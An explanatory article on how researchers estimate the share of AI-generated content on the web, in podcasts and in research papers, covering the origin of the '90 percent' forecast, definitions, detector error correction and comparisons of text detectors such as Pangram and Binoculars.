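# Estimating How Much AI-Generated Content Circulates in Podcasts, Music and Search Results

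## What is being counted

AI-generated content is text, sound, images or video made entirely or mostly by a machine-learning model. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers, companies and trade publications have tried to estimate how much of it there is on web pages and in podcast directories, music catalogues and search results. Their estimates differ widely, partly because they have counted different things.

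### The 90 percent forecast

The most widely repeated number is a forecast that AI would make 90 percent of online content by 2026. People usually attribute it to Europol, the European Union's police agency, but Europol's wording was looser. In *Facing reality?*, a report on deepfakes (video or audio that shows people doing things they never did), its analysts wrote that, by experts' estimates, "as much as 90%" of online content "may be synthetically generated by 2026". They defined synthetic media as media "generated or manipulated" with AI, which would include a holiday photograph with a sky retouched with AI. The report came out on 28 April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, according to eucrim's *Europol Report Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology*. The analysts gave one footnote for the 90 percent, to Nina Schick's 2020 book *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*.

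A journalist searched that book for the number and described the result in Reason's *That Time We Tried To Make Sense of a Statistic*. The number came from Victor Riparbelli, the chief executive of Synthesia, a London company that sells AI-made video. He had told Schick that synthetic video might account for up to 90 percent of all video within three to five years. By the time the claim reached the police report, it covered all online content, it was attributed to "experts" instead of one founder with a commercial interest, and its end date had moved from 2025 to 2026.

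Schick has also given the figure in other forms. In an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media*, Schick gave it as up to 90 percent of audiovisual content by the end of the decade, and twice called it a "punchy stat". In an article for an accountancy body, Schick gave it as 90 percent of online video within five to seven years. If that article dates from about the same time as the book, 2026 falls in the middle of that range, which may be where Europol's year came from. A speaker agency's profile, Riva Media's *Nina Schick author, advisor and speaker, specialising in Generative AI*, gives it as over 90 percent of online content by 2030. Riparbelli (2025), in *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, recalled predicting 95 percent of internet content by 2025, and added that it was hard to measure how close this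 had come to happening.

People who repeated the Europol report's figure made it sound more certain. The headline of Harrison's article *Experts* changed Europol's "may be" to "will be". Kahlert (2023), in *Less is more, but it's already all 'too much'*, treated the figure as Europol's own prediction. As late as September 2026, an article on the University of Technology Sydney's website (UTS, 2026) gave a higher figure of 92 percent.

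The shares measured in 2026 are much lower. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on 10 percent of a random sample of English-language web pages from July. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated the share at about 24 percent for crawlable pages in all languages in August. The search-marketing company Graphite put AI's share of English-language articles at 50 percent early in the year, according to a summary by UTS. These figures don't strictly refute Riparbelli, because he was talking about video and all three teams measured text. Europol's version can't be checked, because it gives no unit or method for measuring "online content".

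### Generated, edited, assisted

People can use a model at any stage of their work, so anyone counting AI content has to define categories. An item is *AI-generated* if a model made it wholly or mainly. It is *AI-edited* if a person wrote it and a model then revised it. *AI-assisted* is the broadest term and covers anything a person made with any help from a model. For example, an article is AI-assisted if a reporter asks a chatbot for headline ideas but writes the text unaided.

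Visokay and colleagues counted generated and edited pages together. Pew Research Center did much the same by using software to score each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI) and setting the cut-off at 0.2. Graphite counted an article only if more than half of it was AI-generated. A blog post that a person drafted and a chatbot polished might therefore count for Pew but not for Graphite. This difference in definition can't explain the gap between Pew's 10 percent and Graphite's 50, because the stricter definition goes with the higher figure.

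Audio is harder to classify than text because AI may produce some parts of a podcast or song and not others. A host may read a script that a chatbot wrote, a synthetic voice may read a script that a person wrote, or two people may record a conversation and use software to remove the background hum. Software that looks for synthetic voices will flag the show with the synthetic voice but not the one with the chatbot's script. In a song, AI may likewise produce any of the lyrics, melody, singing and mix.

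### Page, site, episode, minute

Every percentage also has a unit. For the web it may be a page, an article or a whole site; for audio, a feed (one show), an episode, a track or a minute of sound. The choice of unit changes how much weight each source gets. Visokay and colleagues ranked internet domains by how well other domains link to them and found that the two least-linked tiers held 99 percent of domains but 70.5 percent of pages. A count by site would therefore consist almost entirely of small businesses and personal pages, while a count by page would give large platforms far more weight. In podcasting, a producer who publishes hundreds of three-minute AI episodes under one feed has almost no effect on a count of shows, has some effect on a count of minutes, and may dominate a count of episodes.

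The estimated share also depends on which items are eligible. Visokay and colleagues kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, because it makes little sense to ask who wrote a page with almost no text, such as a login screen. Across all their data, 58 percent of captured pages met this threshold. If none of the excluded pages held AI text, a share of 24 percent among eligible pages would be about 14 percent of all captured pages, and either figure would be defensible.

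### Stock, flow and exposure

*Stock* is all the content available at a given moment. *Flow* is the content published in a given period. *Exposure* is what people actually read or hear. Most of the alarming figures describe flow, but readers tend to mistake them for stock or exposure.

Suppose a podcast catalogue holds 1,000 shows, of which 50 launched this month. The numbers below are invented.

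| What someone might ask | Count | AI share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many of this month's new shows did AI make? | 20 of 50 | 40% |
| How many of all the shows in the catalogue did AI make? | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| How much of this month's listening went to AI shows? | 1,000 of 100,000 hours | 1% |

All three percentages are correct. The 40 percent matters to anyone who has to review new submissions, and the 1 percent matters to anyone who wants to know what listeners hear. In this catalogue, the average AI show gets 10 hours of listening a month, and the average human show gets 110.

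The stock and flow shares also change at different rates. If 50 shows keep launching every month, 20 of them AI-made, and none are deleted, then after a year AI accounts for 340 of 1,600 shows, or 21 percent. The flow share is still 40 percent, so someone who tracked only new shows would report that AI had levelled off, even though its share of the whole catalogue had doubled.

Pew's data contain a real example of this. In the July 2026 sample, 10 percent of all pages showed signs of AI, compared with 35 percent of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Both figures used the same software and cut-off, but the first is lower because much of the web is older than chatbots. Graphite's 50 percent is also a flow figure, which largely explains why it is so much higher than Pew's 10 percent.

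Exposure is the hardest of the three to measure, because the companies that know what people read and play seldom publish it. Visokay and colleagues used PageRank as a stand-in. A site's PageRank rises with each incoming link, and rises more when the linking site is itself well linked. The best-linked tier, a few hundred domains, had 4.2 percent of the pages but 30.2 percent of the total PageRank. In August 2026, AI text was on 11.6 percent of that tier's pages, compared with 27.5 percent in the least-linked tier. Links don't measure readership directly, so this gives only a rough idea of exposure, but it suggests that the web people visit contains less AI text than the web as a whole.

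### Where the lists come from

To estimate a share, a researcher needs a *sampling frame*, the list from which to draw items. Google states in its guide for website owners that there is no central registry of web pages. Both Pew's team and Visokay's used Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that scans the public web roughly once a month and publishes an index of what it captured. Researchers can draw pages at random from the index and know each page's chance of selection. The index probably contains few pages behind paywalls and logins. Only 10 to 15 percent of the pages in Pew's samples carried a publication date, so Pew's 35 percent describes dated pages and may not hold for the rest.

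Podcasts do have lists, because of how they are distributed. The maker uploads each episode to a hosting company, which stores the audio and publishes a *feed*, a machine-readable RSS file with the show's details and all its episodes. The maker submits the feed to directories, and apps such as Apple Podcasts and Spotify then fetch it and update their listings automatically, as the hosting company Acast describes in *How podcast RSS distribution works (and how to set up your feed)*. Apple by default shares its catalogue with outside services, including the apps Overcast and Pocket Casts, so many apps offer much the same shows. The catalogue does not include private feeds, which listeners add by entering an address. When someone presses play, or an app fetches a new episode of a show its user follows, the host's server logs a request. According to IAB UK, the advertising industry's rules count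 this as a *download* once the server has sent at least a minute of audio, and repeat requests within a 24-hour window count once. IAB Tech Lab, which writes the rules, chose the word because analytics companies usually cannot tell whether anybody listened. The window can also be interpreted in different ways. PPC Land describes a draft revision of the rules with a worked example in which three kinds of window give three different totals from the same server logs.

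Search engines work in stages, and pages drop out at each one. Google's crawler, a program that follows links from known pages to new ones, downloads only some of the pages it discovers. Google's systems then analyse each page, group near-duplicates, choose one page to represent each group, and store what they keep in an index. Google lists low quality among its reasons for leaving a page out. When someone types a query, the ranking software picks matching pages from the index and orders them by hundreds of factors, including the searcher's location, language and device. A *generative search engine* answers with model-written text that cites web pages. According to Google, the ranking systems for its AI Overviews and AI Mode retrieve pages from the ordinary index, and a model composes an answer with links to them. The model also issues related queries of its own, so a question about a weedy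 lawn may lead to a search for the best herbicides. A searcher can therefore see AI text in a ranked page that a model wrote or in the answer itself. Outsiders cannot draw pages at random from Google's index, so researchers start from a list of queries, and their percentages apply to those queries.

### How to tell that AI made something

One way to count AI-generated content is to ask makers whether they used AI. Some disclose it, and a platform can pass this on to its users as a label. Fortune (2026) gives Pinterest's labels on AI-generated images as an example of labelling, though a label alone doesn't show whether it is based on the maker's disclosure or the platform's own checks. People who flood a podcast directory with cheaply made shows have little reason to disclose AI use, so a count of disclosed items is best read as a minimum.

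Companies that build generators can also mark their output. A *watermark* is a signal that the software hides in the text, image or sound, and *metadata* is a record of origin attached to the file. If the scheme is well made, finding the mark is strong evidence that the content is AI-generated. A missing mark proves little, because many generators don't add one and editing or re-saving a file can remove it. Riparbelli, whose company makes a generator, has called for watermarking "that survives edits".

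*Detectors* work without anyone's cooperation. A detector is a program that scores an item for patterns more common in model output than in human work, and flags the item if the score passes a *threshold*, like Pew's 0.2. The *flagged share* is the share of items it flags, and the *prevalence* is the share that AI made. The two are rarely equal, since every detector flags some human work (false positives) and misses some AI work. Researchers can measure false positives with a *negative control*, a set of items they know to be human-made, usually because the items are older than the generators. Pew's detector flagged about 1 percent of the pages from the 2021 and 2022 crawls, most of which date from before ChatGPT.

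## From flagged share to true share

Researchers can estimate the true share of AI work from the share a detector flags if they know how often it flags human work and how often it misses AI work. The method comes from medical screening, where tests also miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. Statisticians call it the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who popularised it in a 1978 paper.

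### The formula

*Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of AI-made items that a detector flags. *Specificity* (Sp) is the share of human-made items that it leaves unflagged, so the false-positive rate is 1 − Sp. Let p be the prevalence and q the flagged share.

AI-made items are a fraction p of the collection, and the detector flags a fraction Se of them, which contributes p × Se to the flagged share. Human-made items are the other 1 − p, and the detector wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp of them. Adding the two gives

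q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives q = (1 − Sp) + p × (Se + Sp − 1). So the flagged share equals the false-positive rate when a collection holds no AI content, and it rises in a straight line until it equals the sensitivity when everything is AI-made. Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The numerator is the flagged share minus the false-positive rate. The denominator is the gap between how often the detector flags AI items and how often it flags human ones. A perfect detector has a gap of 1, and then p equals q. A detector that guesses at random flags the same share of any collection, so the gap is 0 and the formula is undefined.

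Most detectors fall in between, and dividing by the gap magnifies every error. With a gap of 0.8, a one-point error in the flagged share becomes 1.25 points in the estimate; with a gap of 0.1, it becomes 10 points. A one-point error in the assumed specificity moves the estimate by about (1 − p) / (Se + Sp − 1) points, and a one-point error in the assumed sensitivity moves it by about p / (Se + Sp − 1). When AI content is rare, p is close to zero, so errors in specificity matter far more than errors in sensitivity.

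Chance in the sampling adds its own error. For a random sample of n items and a detector whose rates are known exactly, the variance of the estimate is

q(1 − q) / [n × (Se + Sp − 1)²]

In practice researchers measure the rates on samples too. Rosin, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence*, a paper about surveys of Covid antibodies, give the variance with that included. Where n₁ is the number of known positives (here, AI items) and n₂ the number of known negatives (human items), it is

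[q(1 − q)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/n₁ + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/n₂] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

A bigger main sample shrinks only the term with n in it.

### Three worked cases

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 72 percent and a false-positive rate of 4.5 percent, roughly what Visokay and colleagues measured for their main detector on English pages, and that it flags 20 percent of a sample. The estimated true share is (0.20 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045), or about 23 percent. In a sample of 1,000 pages, the detector would have missed 64 of 230 AI pages and flagged 35 of 770 human pages. The misses outnumber the false alarms, so the true share is higher than the flagged share. With this detector, the two errors cancel out when about 14 percent of pages are AI-generated, and below that the flagged share is too high.

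Correcting the flagged share for detector errors widens the margin of error. With 1,000 pages, the 95 percent margin is plus or minus 2.5 percentage points before correction. After correction, it is 3.7 points if the detector's error rates are known exactly, and 5.4 points if the researcher estimated each rate from 200 items. If each rate is estimated from 200 items, the margin would still be 3.9 points with an unlimited number of pages.

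The second case has very little AI content. Suppose the true prevalence is 2 percent, the sensitivity is 0.90 and the specificity is 0.95. Of 10,000 items, 200 are AI-made, and the detector flags 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 human items. The flagged share is 6.7 percent, more than three times the true share, and only 180 of the 670 flags, about 27 percent, are correct. Although the detector seems accurate, human items are so common that the 5 percent it wrongly flags outnumber all the AI items. The formula still recovers the true 2 percent, provided the specificity really is 0.95.

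In the third case, the analyst still assumes a specificity of 0.95, but the true value is 0.97 and everything else is unchanged. The detector now flags 180 AI items and 294 human ones, or 4.74 percent of the sample. The analyst expects 5 percent from false positives alone, so the corrected estimate is (0.0474 − 0.05) / 0.85, or −0.3 percent, which suggests there is no AI content. The reverse two-point error, assuming 0.97 when the truth is 0.95, gives 4.3 percent, more than double the true share.

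Negative estimates can also arise by chance, and Rosin and colleagues report one from a real antibody survey in North Carolina. Analysts usually replace them with zero. That is sensible for a single estimate, but if it is done across many months or categories, the average will be too high, because the replacement raises some estimates that are too low without lowering any that are too high.

### Where the error rates come from

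Researchers measure sensitivity on items known to be AI-generated, usually from a *benchmark*, a labelled collection built by prompting models. They measure specificity on negative controls, usually text from before 2022, much as antibody researchers use blood drawn in 2019 or earlier. The old text can come from the same source as the new, so the false-positive rate applies to the kind of page being counted.

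A detector's false positive rate in practice often differs from its rate on a benchmark. Visokay and colleagues set their main detector's threshold to flag 1 percent of the human text in a benchmark. The detector flagged 4.5 percent of old web pages in English only and 28.5 percent of those in English plus another language. The false positives clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered the detector. A researcher who trusted the benchmark would have counted most of the flagged pages as AI.

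Old material also has weaknesses as a control. If the detector was trained on the same text, it will look better than it is, which is why *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of mathematical papers, leaves out the year that supplied most of the training data. Any AI text in the old material counts as a false positive if the detector flags it, which pushes later estimates down. A false-positive rate also applies to only one definition of a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found a much higher rate for one detector when it counted "mixed" verdicts as well as "AI" verdicts. Archives also can't show how a detector handles what people write now, about new subjects and on redesigned sites.

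Sensitivity is harder to estimate, because nobody can label the AI pages on the open web. Visokay and colleagues first measured a sensitivity of 0.899 for fully AI-generated English text, but it fell to 0.725 when they removed the part of the benchmark that overlapped with the detector's training data. Using the higher number would have understated the prevalence by roughly a fifth. Benchmarks also go out of date as new models appear, and they seldom include text reworked to avoid detection. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), fewer than 4 percent of AI text samples remained detectable after software rewrote them to sound human.

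### Estimating the share without labelling any document

*Mixture estimation* estimates the AI share of a whole collection without classifying individual items. As a hypothetical example, suppose the word "commendable" appears in 1 of every 1,000 sentences that people write and 10 of every 1,000 that a model writes. If it appears in 2 of every 1,000 sentences in the collection and α is the AI share, then 10α + 1 × (1 − α) = 2, so α is one ninth, or about 11 percent.

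This is the Rogan-Gladen correction again, with a single word as a terrible detector. Its sensitivity is 1 percent and its false-positive rate is 0.1 percent. The correction divides by the difference, 0.009, so any error in the word's measured frequency becomes more than a hundred times larger in the estimated share. Using many words and a great many sentences reduces this error.

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, introduced this approach to measure AI use in the reports that researchers write on papers submitted to AI conferences. They took reports from 2018 to 2022 as human text. For AI text, they gave a model the same papers and the same reviewing instructions. From the two collections they worked out how often each adjective turns up in human and in AI sentences, and so how probable any sentence x is under each, P(x) and Q(x), given the adjectives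 that it contains and lacks. They treated the new reports as draws from the mixture (1 − α)P + αQ and chose the α that maximises

the sum, over all sentences x, of log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

which is the AI share that makes the observed sentences most probable.

In tests on blends of known human and AI reports, with the AI share ranging from 0 to 25 percent, the method's estimates came within 2.4 points of the truth. For reports written after ChatGPT's release, the estimated share of sentences that a model had written or substantially changed was 6.5 percent at one conference, 9.1 and 10.6 percent at two others, and 16.9 percent at a fourth. Estimates for reports from before ChatGPT at the first three conferences were 1.6 to 2.4 percent, which indicates how large a false signal to expect. The estimated share showed no significant rise for reports in the *Nature* family of journals.

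Mixture estimates count some uses of AI but not others. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct only the typos and grammar in human reports, the estimate barely moved. The method did count a report as AI text when a model had expanded it from a reviewer's bullet points. The estimate also depends on how closely Q matches the models and prompts people use, and on human vocabulary staying the same. The validation blends can't test either condition, because both halves of each blend resemble the collections used to build P and Q.

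### A correction applied to research papers

Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, used mixture estimation to study arXiv, a server where researchers post papers, and then had to correct their estimates. In October 2025 arXiv announced that its computer science section would stop accepting unpublished review and position papers, citing a rise in AI-generated ones without giving figures. Elazar and Antoniak sampled 500 computer science papers a month from 2020 to 2025 and had a language model sort them into review papers and others. They then estimated the AI share of each group from titles and abstracts, using both the method of Liang and colleagues and Pangram, a commercial detector.

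Pangram flagged none of the papers from 2020 to 2022. The mixture method put their AI share at 13.1 percent for review papers and 1.9 percent for the rest, although the true shares must have been close to zero. Elazar and Antoniak treated these estimates as false-positive rates (FPR) and assumed that the method misses nothing (Se = 1), which reduces the formula to p = (q − FPR) / (1 − FPR). The uncorrected mixture estimates in the table come from applying this formula in reverse to the corrected ones.

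| Computer science papers, 2023–2025 | Review papers | Other papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture estimate, uncorrected | about 31.7% | about 15.6% |
| False-positive rate, from 2020–2022 papers | 13.1% | 1.9% |
| Mixture estimate, corrected | 21.4% | 14.0% |
| Pangram, uncorrected | 20.0% | 11.4% |

The correction cuts the difference between the two groups from 16 points to 7. More than half of the apparent gap came from a writing style that review papers already had before ChatGPT existed. Applying a single false-positive rate of 1.9 percent to both groups would have left the estimate for review papers at about 30 percent, so the groups needed separate rates.

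The assumption that the method misses nothing is much shakier. If it missed 20 percent of AI papers, the same raw figures would imply AI shares of about 28 percent for review papers and 18 percent for the others. Elazar and Antoniak also point out that they assume the false-positive pattern stays stable over time.

The close match with Pangram is less reassuring than it looks, since the three-year averages agree partly because yearly differences offset each other. For review papers, the corrected mixture estimate rose from 12.9 percent in 2023 to 28.2 percent in 2025, while Pangram's share rose from 7.4 to 43.3 percent. A mixture method tuned to the vocabulary of older models would fall behind in this way, though the data don't prove that this happened.

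The "AI-generated" count may also include many human papers with AI-written abstracts. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 57.9 percent of them. Even so, a ban on reviews would miss most of the AI-generated papers, which is the finding that matters most for arXiv's policy. That finding depends on volume, and the corrected estimates for 2025 imply about 3,400 AI-generated review papers and 26,700 others.

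### Several detectors with unknown error rates

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that researchers without a trustworthy benchmark or control can still estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests by applying both to everyone in two populations with different prevalences. Two tests on one population produce four outcomes (both positive, both negative, and two kinds of disagreement). The shares of these outcomes must add up to one, so they supply three independent numbers. The five unknowns are two sensitivities, two specificities and one prevalence. A second population supplies three more numbers but adds only one unknown, its prevalence. With six numbers and six unknowns, the equations can be solved. Statisticians call this a *latent-class* model, because nobody observes the true class of any item.

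The equations have two solutions that fit the data equally well. Swapping "sick" with "healthy" and adjusting the error rates to match turns one solution into the other. The researcher picks the solution in which the tests do better than chance.

Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, with data from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7 percent of the first group and 71.7 percent of the second were infected, and that the two tests missed 3.4 and 3.1 percent of infected people. Among patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, the tests had missed 3.0 and 3.3 percent.

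The method works only if each test has the same error rates in both populations and the two tests make their mistakes independently. For AI items, this means that a miss by one detector doesn't change the chance that the other misses too. If two detectors each catch 70 percent of AI items, both will miss 9 percent of them when their misses are independent, but 30 percent when they miss exactly the same ones. In the second case, a model that assumes independence will count many of the shared misses as human work, so its prevalence estimate will be too low.

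Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independence for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own pair of skin tests was doubtful by that standard, although the comparison with culture came out well. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated groups of 500 patients who each took five tests, four of them similar. Wrongly assuming independence biased the estimated error rates, and the intervals around them missed the true values too often. They recommend allowing for dependence even when its presence is uncertain, since doing so reduces precision only slightly.

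AI detectors can make the same mistakes, since several may learn from similar examples. Visokay and colleagues chose two that work on different principles and tested whether their errors were independent. On 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance, which suggests that their false positives were independent. Their misses on known AI text were moderately correlated (0.27 on one benchmark, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), which biases the estimate downwards. The researchers left out a third detector, from the same developer as one of the two, because its misses overlapped much more. The method also requires a detector to have equal error rates on both populations, which is hard to achieve on the web. For example, one detector's false-positive rate was 4.5 percent on English-only pages and 28.5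 percent on bilingual pages.

### Carrying the uncertainty into the interval

Sensitivity and specificity are both estimates, and putting a single value for each into the formula hides their uncertainty. One remedy is to repeat the calculation many times with slightly different rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this in a related setting, where a language model had sorted 65,704 pairs of items from peer reviews into "similar" and "not similar". The paper measured the model's error rates on only 164 pairs, so it drew 10,000 random sets of error rates consistent with that small sample, applied the correction with each, and reported the range that held 95 percent of the results.

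A Bayesian model does this more thoroughly. The researcher starts with a range of plausible values, called a *prior*, for the prevalence and for each error rate, and the data then narrow these ranges together. The prior rules out a prevalence below zero. The researcher can also let error rates differ between kinds of page, or let results differ between benchmarks, and the interval widens accordingly. Visokay and colleagues built their web estimate this way and also allowed both error rates to shift once after 2021, in case the detectors behave differently on newer text.

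Even so, flags alone cannot separate a change in sensitivity from a change in prevalence. With a false-positive rate of 4.5 percent, a flagged share of 20 percent fits a prevalence of 19 percent if the detector catches 85 percent of AI pages, and a prevalence of 28 percent if it catches 60 percent. Scanning more unlabelled pages with the same detector would not show which is correct. The model of Visokay and colleagues distinguishes between them using a prior on how far sensitivity could have drifted, so its interval depends on that prior being about right.

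## Controlled tests of text detectors

Researchers measure a detector's sensitivity and specificity by running it on texts whose origin they know. Commercial detectors do very well on easy texts, such as an essay a model wrote from a one-line prompt, but noticeably worse on edited, translated or deliberately disguised text, which the web also contains. An estimate of prevalence therefore depends heavily on which test the error rates came from.

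### Two kinds of detector

To build a *supervised classifier*, a developer trains a pretrained language model on many texts labelled human or AI until its output matches the labels. The commercial detector Pangram works this way. Its maker, also called Pangram, reports a training corpus of 100 million human documents, to which it adds AI texts it generates. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes how the classifier splits a submitted text into segments, gives each a probability of being AI-generated, and combines these into an overall score and a label. The classifier gives no reasons that a reader could check.

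The company has also released a smaller classifier, Open Pangram, which anyone can download. Pew used it for its web study, and Visokay and colleagues made it their main detector. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) sorts Open Pangram's scores into human (below 0.16), AI-edited (0.16 to 0.63) and AI-generated (above 0.63). Pew's threshold of 0.2 is near the bottom of the AI-edited range.

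*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) introduced Binoculars, a detector that needs no labelled examples. It uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). The "surprise" of the token that actually comes next is the negative logarithm of its probability, so less probable tokens have higher surprise. A text's *log-perplexity* is the average surprise of its tokens. Models tend to choose probable tokens, so their text usually has a lower log-perplexity than people's.

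Perplexity alone is a poor guide because subject matter affects it too. A model's essay on an obscure topic may score higher than a person's cover letter. Binoculars corrects for this with a second language model. At each position, it calculates how surprising the next token would be to one model, on average, if the other model's probabilities determined that token. The average over the text is the log *cross-perplexity*, and the score is

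B = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity

Lower scores suggest that a text is AI-generated. If the cross-perplexity term is 2.0, a text with an average surprise of 1.8 scores 0.9, and one with an average of 2.4 scores 1.2.

GPTZero, another commercial detector, is harder to categorize. Epoch AI, a research group, describes it as relying on perplexity and on how much perplexity varies within a text. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) describe it in *Synthetic Sources?* as a hierarchical classifier.

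### Choosing a threshold

Researchers usually set a detector's threshold by scoring human-written texts and picking the value that flags only a chosen share of them, often 1 percent. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) set its Binoculars threshold this way.

A detector's raw score means little by itself. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on AI versions of each passage by four models. For Pangram, the threshold that best separated human from AI text was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean a 50 percent chance that AI wrote the text.

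The choice of threshold can greatly change a detector's measured accuracy. With the best threshold for each genre, the commercial detector Originality.ai missed less than 5 percent of AI passages in every category. With a single threshold of 0.5, it missed 37 percent of the passages by Claude Opus 4, and at 0.9 it missed 42 percent. Half the passages were novel excerpts, for which its best threshold was only 0.003. Jabarian and Imas picked the genre thresholds after seeing which passages were AI-generated, so the error rates at those thresholds are best cases.

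### Five detectors on the same texts

Visokay and colleagues compared five detectors: Open Pangram, a sibling of it built on an older model, Binoculars with two different pairs of language models, and Pangram 4, the company's paid product. They used four benchmarks:

- *RAID* covers many subjects and many generators, mostly from around 2023.
- *EditLens*, which Pangram's developers released, pairs human texts with versions that newer models wrote or edited.
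- A multilingual collection adds text in other languages, with the AI part again from 2023-era models.
- *AITDNA*, which comes from *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026), has 353 English texts by recruited authors. They wrote 95 unaided and 258 together with a current model, which supplied a median of 77 percent of the tokens.

The researchers dropped a model related to Open Pangram, which caught only 0.5 percent of AI text in other languages, and the weaker version of Binoculars. They also left Pangram 4 out of the main estimate, partly because of its cost. The table compares the two detectors they used, each with a threshold meant to flag 1 percent of human text.

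| Share of texts flagged | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI text in English (RAID) | 72.0% | 72.7% |
| Co-written English text (AITDNA) | 94.2% | 34.1% |
| AI text in other languages | 36.3% | 15.1% |
| Web pages from before 2022, English only | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Web pages from before 2022, English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| English-only pages of 500–900 characters, before 2022 | 3.7% | 6.9% |
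| English-only pages of 1,800 characters or more, before 2022 | 5.9% | 1.3% |

Open Pangram and Binoculars are equally good at catching English text that a model wrote alone, but they differ greatly on co-written text. Open Pangram's 94.2 percent is less impressive than it looks for counting AI-generated pages, because it also flags at least a quarter of the AITDNA texts in which a model wrote less than a quarter of the words. Binoculars errs the other way, flagging fewer than half of the texts in which a model wrote more than three-quarters of the words.

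Each detector's false-positive rate varies with the type of page. Bilingual pages made up about a quarter of the old pages that both detectors scored, but they produced about two thirds of Open Pangram's false positives. Among English-only pages, Open Pangram makes more mistakes on long pages and Binoculars on short ones. Open Pangram also makes more mistakes on .com sites than on .gov and .edu sites. A raw comparison of commercial and university websites would therefore partly reflect differences in false-positive rates.

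The benchmark results can also be misleading. Open Pangram did almost perfectly on EditLens because it had been trained on other texts from that collection. This overlap raised its measured sensitivity from 0.725 to 0.899. EditLens is still a fair test for Binoculars, which doesn't train on labelled data.

Open Pangram's detection rate of 36.3 percent for other languages seems to reflect a weakness of the detector rather than the benchmark, since Pangram 4 caught 70.8 percent of the same texts. The rate is still only a rough estimate for the non-English pages in the web sample, because more than half of them are in languages that none of the benchmarks cover.

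### Misses that detectors share

Running two detectors adds little if they miss the same texts, as the two Pangram products often do. On RAID, Pangram 4 missed 36 percent of the AI texts that Open Pangram missed, but only 4 percent of those that Open Pangram caught. If their misses were unrelated, both figures would be about 13 percent, Pangram 4's overall miss rate, and about 3.5 percent of the AI texts would get past both products. The actual share was about 10 percent. The products come from one developer and may share training data or methods.

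Pangram 4 and Open Pangram behave quite differently on human text. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022. It flagged 2 of them, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. Pangram 4 is therefore a useful check on Open Pangram's false alarms, but agreement between the two is weak evidence about what both have missed.

The correlation between Binoculars' misses and Open Pangram's is 0.27 on RAID, 0.18 on AITDNA and 0.48 on the English part of the multilingual collection. Even when this correlation is low, a second detector can add very little. On AITDNA, Open Pangram flagged all 88 of the co-written texts that Binoculars flagged.

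Binoculars seems to perform even worse on real web pages than on the benchmarks. It caught 34 to 73 percent of AI text there, but it flags only 8 to 13 percent of the pages that Open Pangram flags in the most recent crawls. Open Pangram's false positives and its tendency to flag edited text explain part of the gap. Even so, in the statistical model of Visokay and colleagues, Binoculars performs at about chance level on some kinds of page, so their web estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram.

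### A curated test and a harder one

Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram and GPTZero to choose a detector for an audit of the sources that AI search tools cite. Their curated set had 200 human texts from RAID and 200 AI texts, including research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles. Both detectors classified every text correctly.

Allaham and Diakopoulos then collected 105 recent articles, taking 15 at random from the "latest news" section of each of seven news, lifestyle, entertainment and technology sites. A published report on "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI content, had named these sites as publishers of AI-generated material. Pangram labelled 58 articles as AI, 17 as mixed and 30 as human, with full confidence on average in the human labels. GPTZero labelled 68 as AI, 5 as mixed and 32 as human. The researchers then counted most of the mixed articles as AI,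 which raised the AI totals to 72 for Pangram and 73 for GPTZero.

If AI wrote all 105 articles, each detector missed about 30 percent of them. But nobody checked the articles one by one, and a site that publishes AI text may also publish human work. Both detectors labeled the same 23 articles human, though independent misses at those rates would overlap on only about 10. Either the detectors tend to miss the same kinds of AI text, or people wrote some of the articles. The 30 percent miss rate is best read as an upper limit for these sites.

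Two good detectors can also disagree about news articles in general. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had flagged as AI and 500 that it had called human. GPTZero called 108 of the flagged articles human, but flagged only 10 of the others. Without knowing who wrote the 108 articles, we can't tell which detector was wrong.

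### Imitation, editing and short texts

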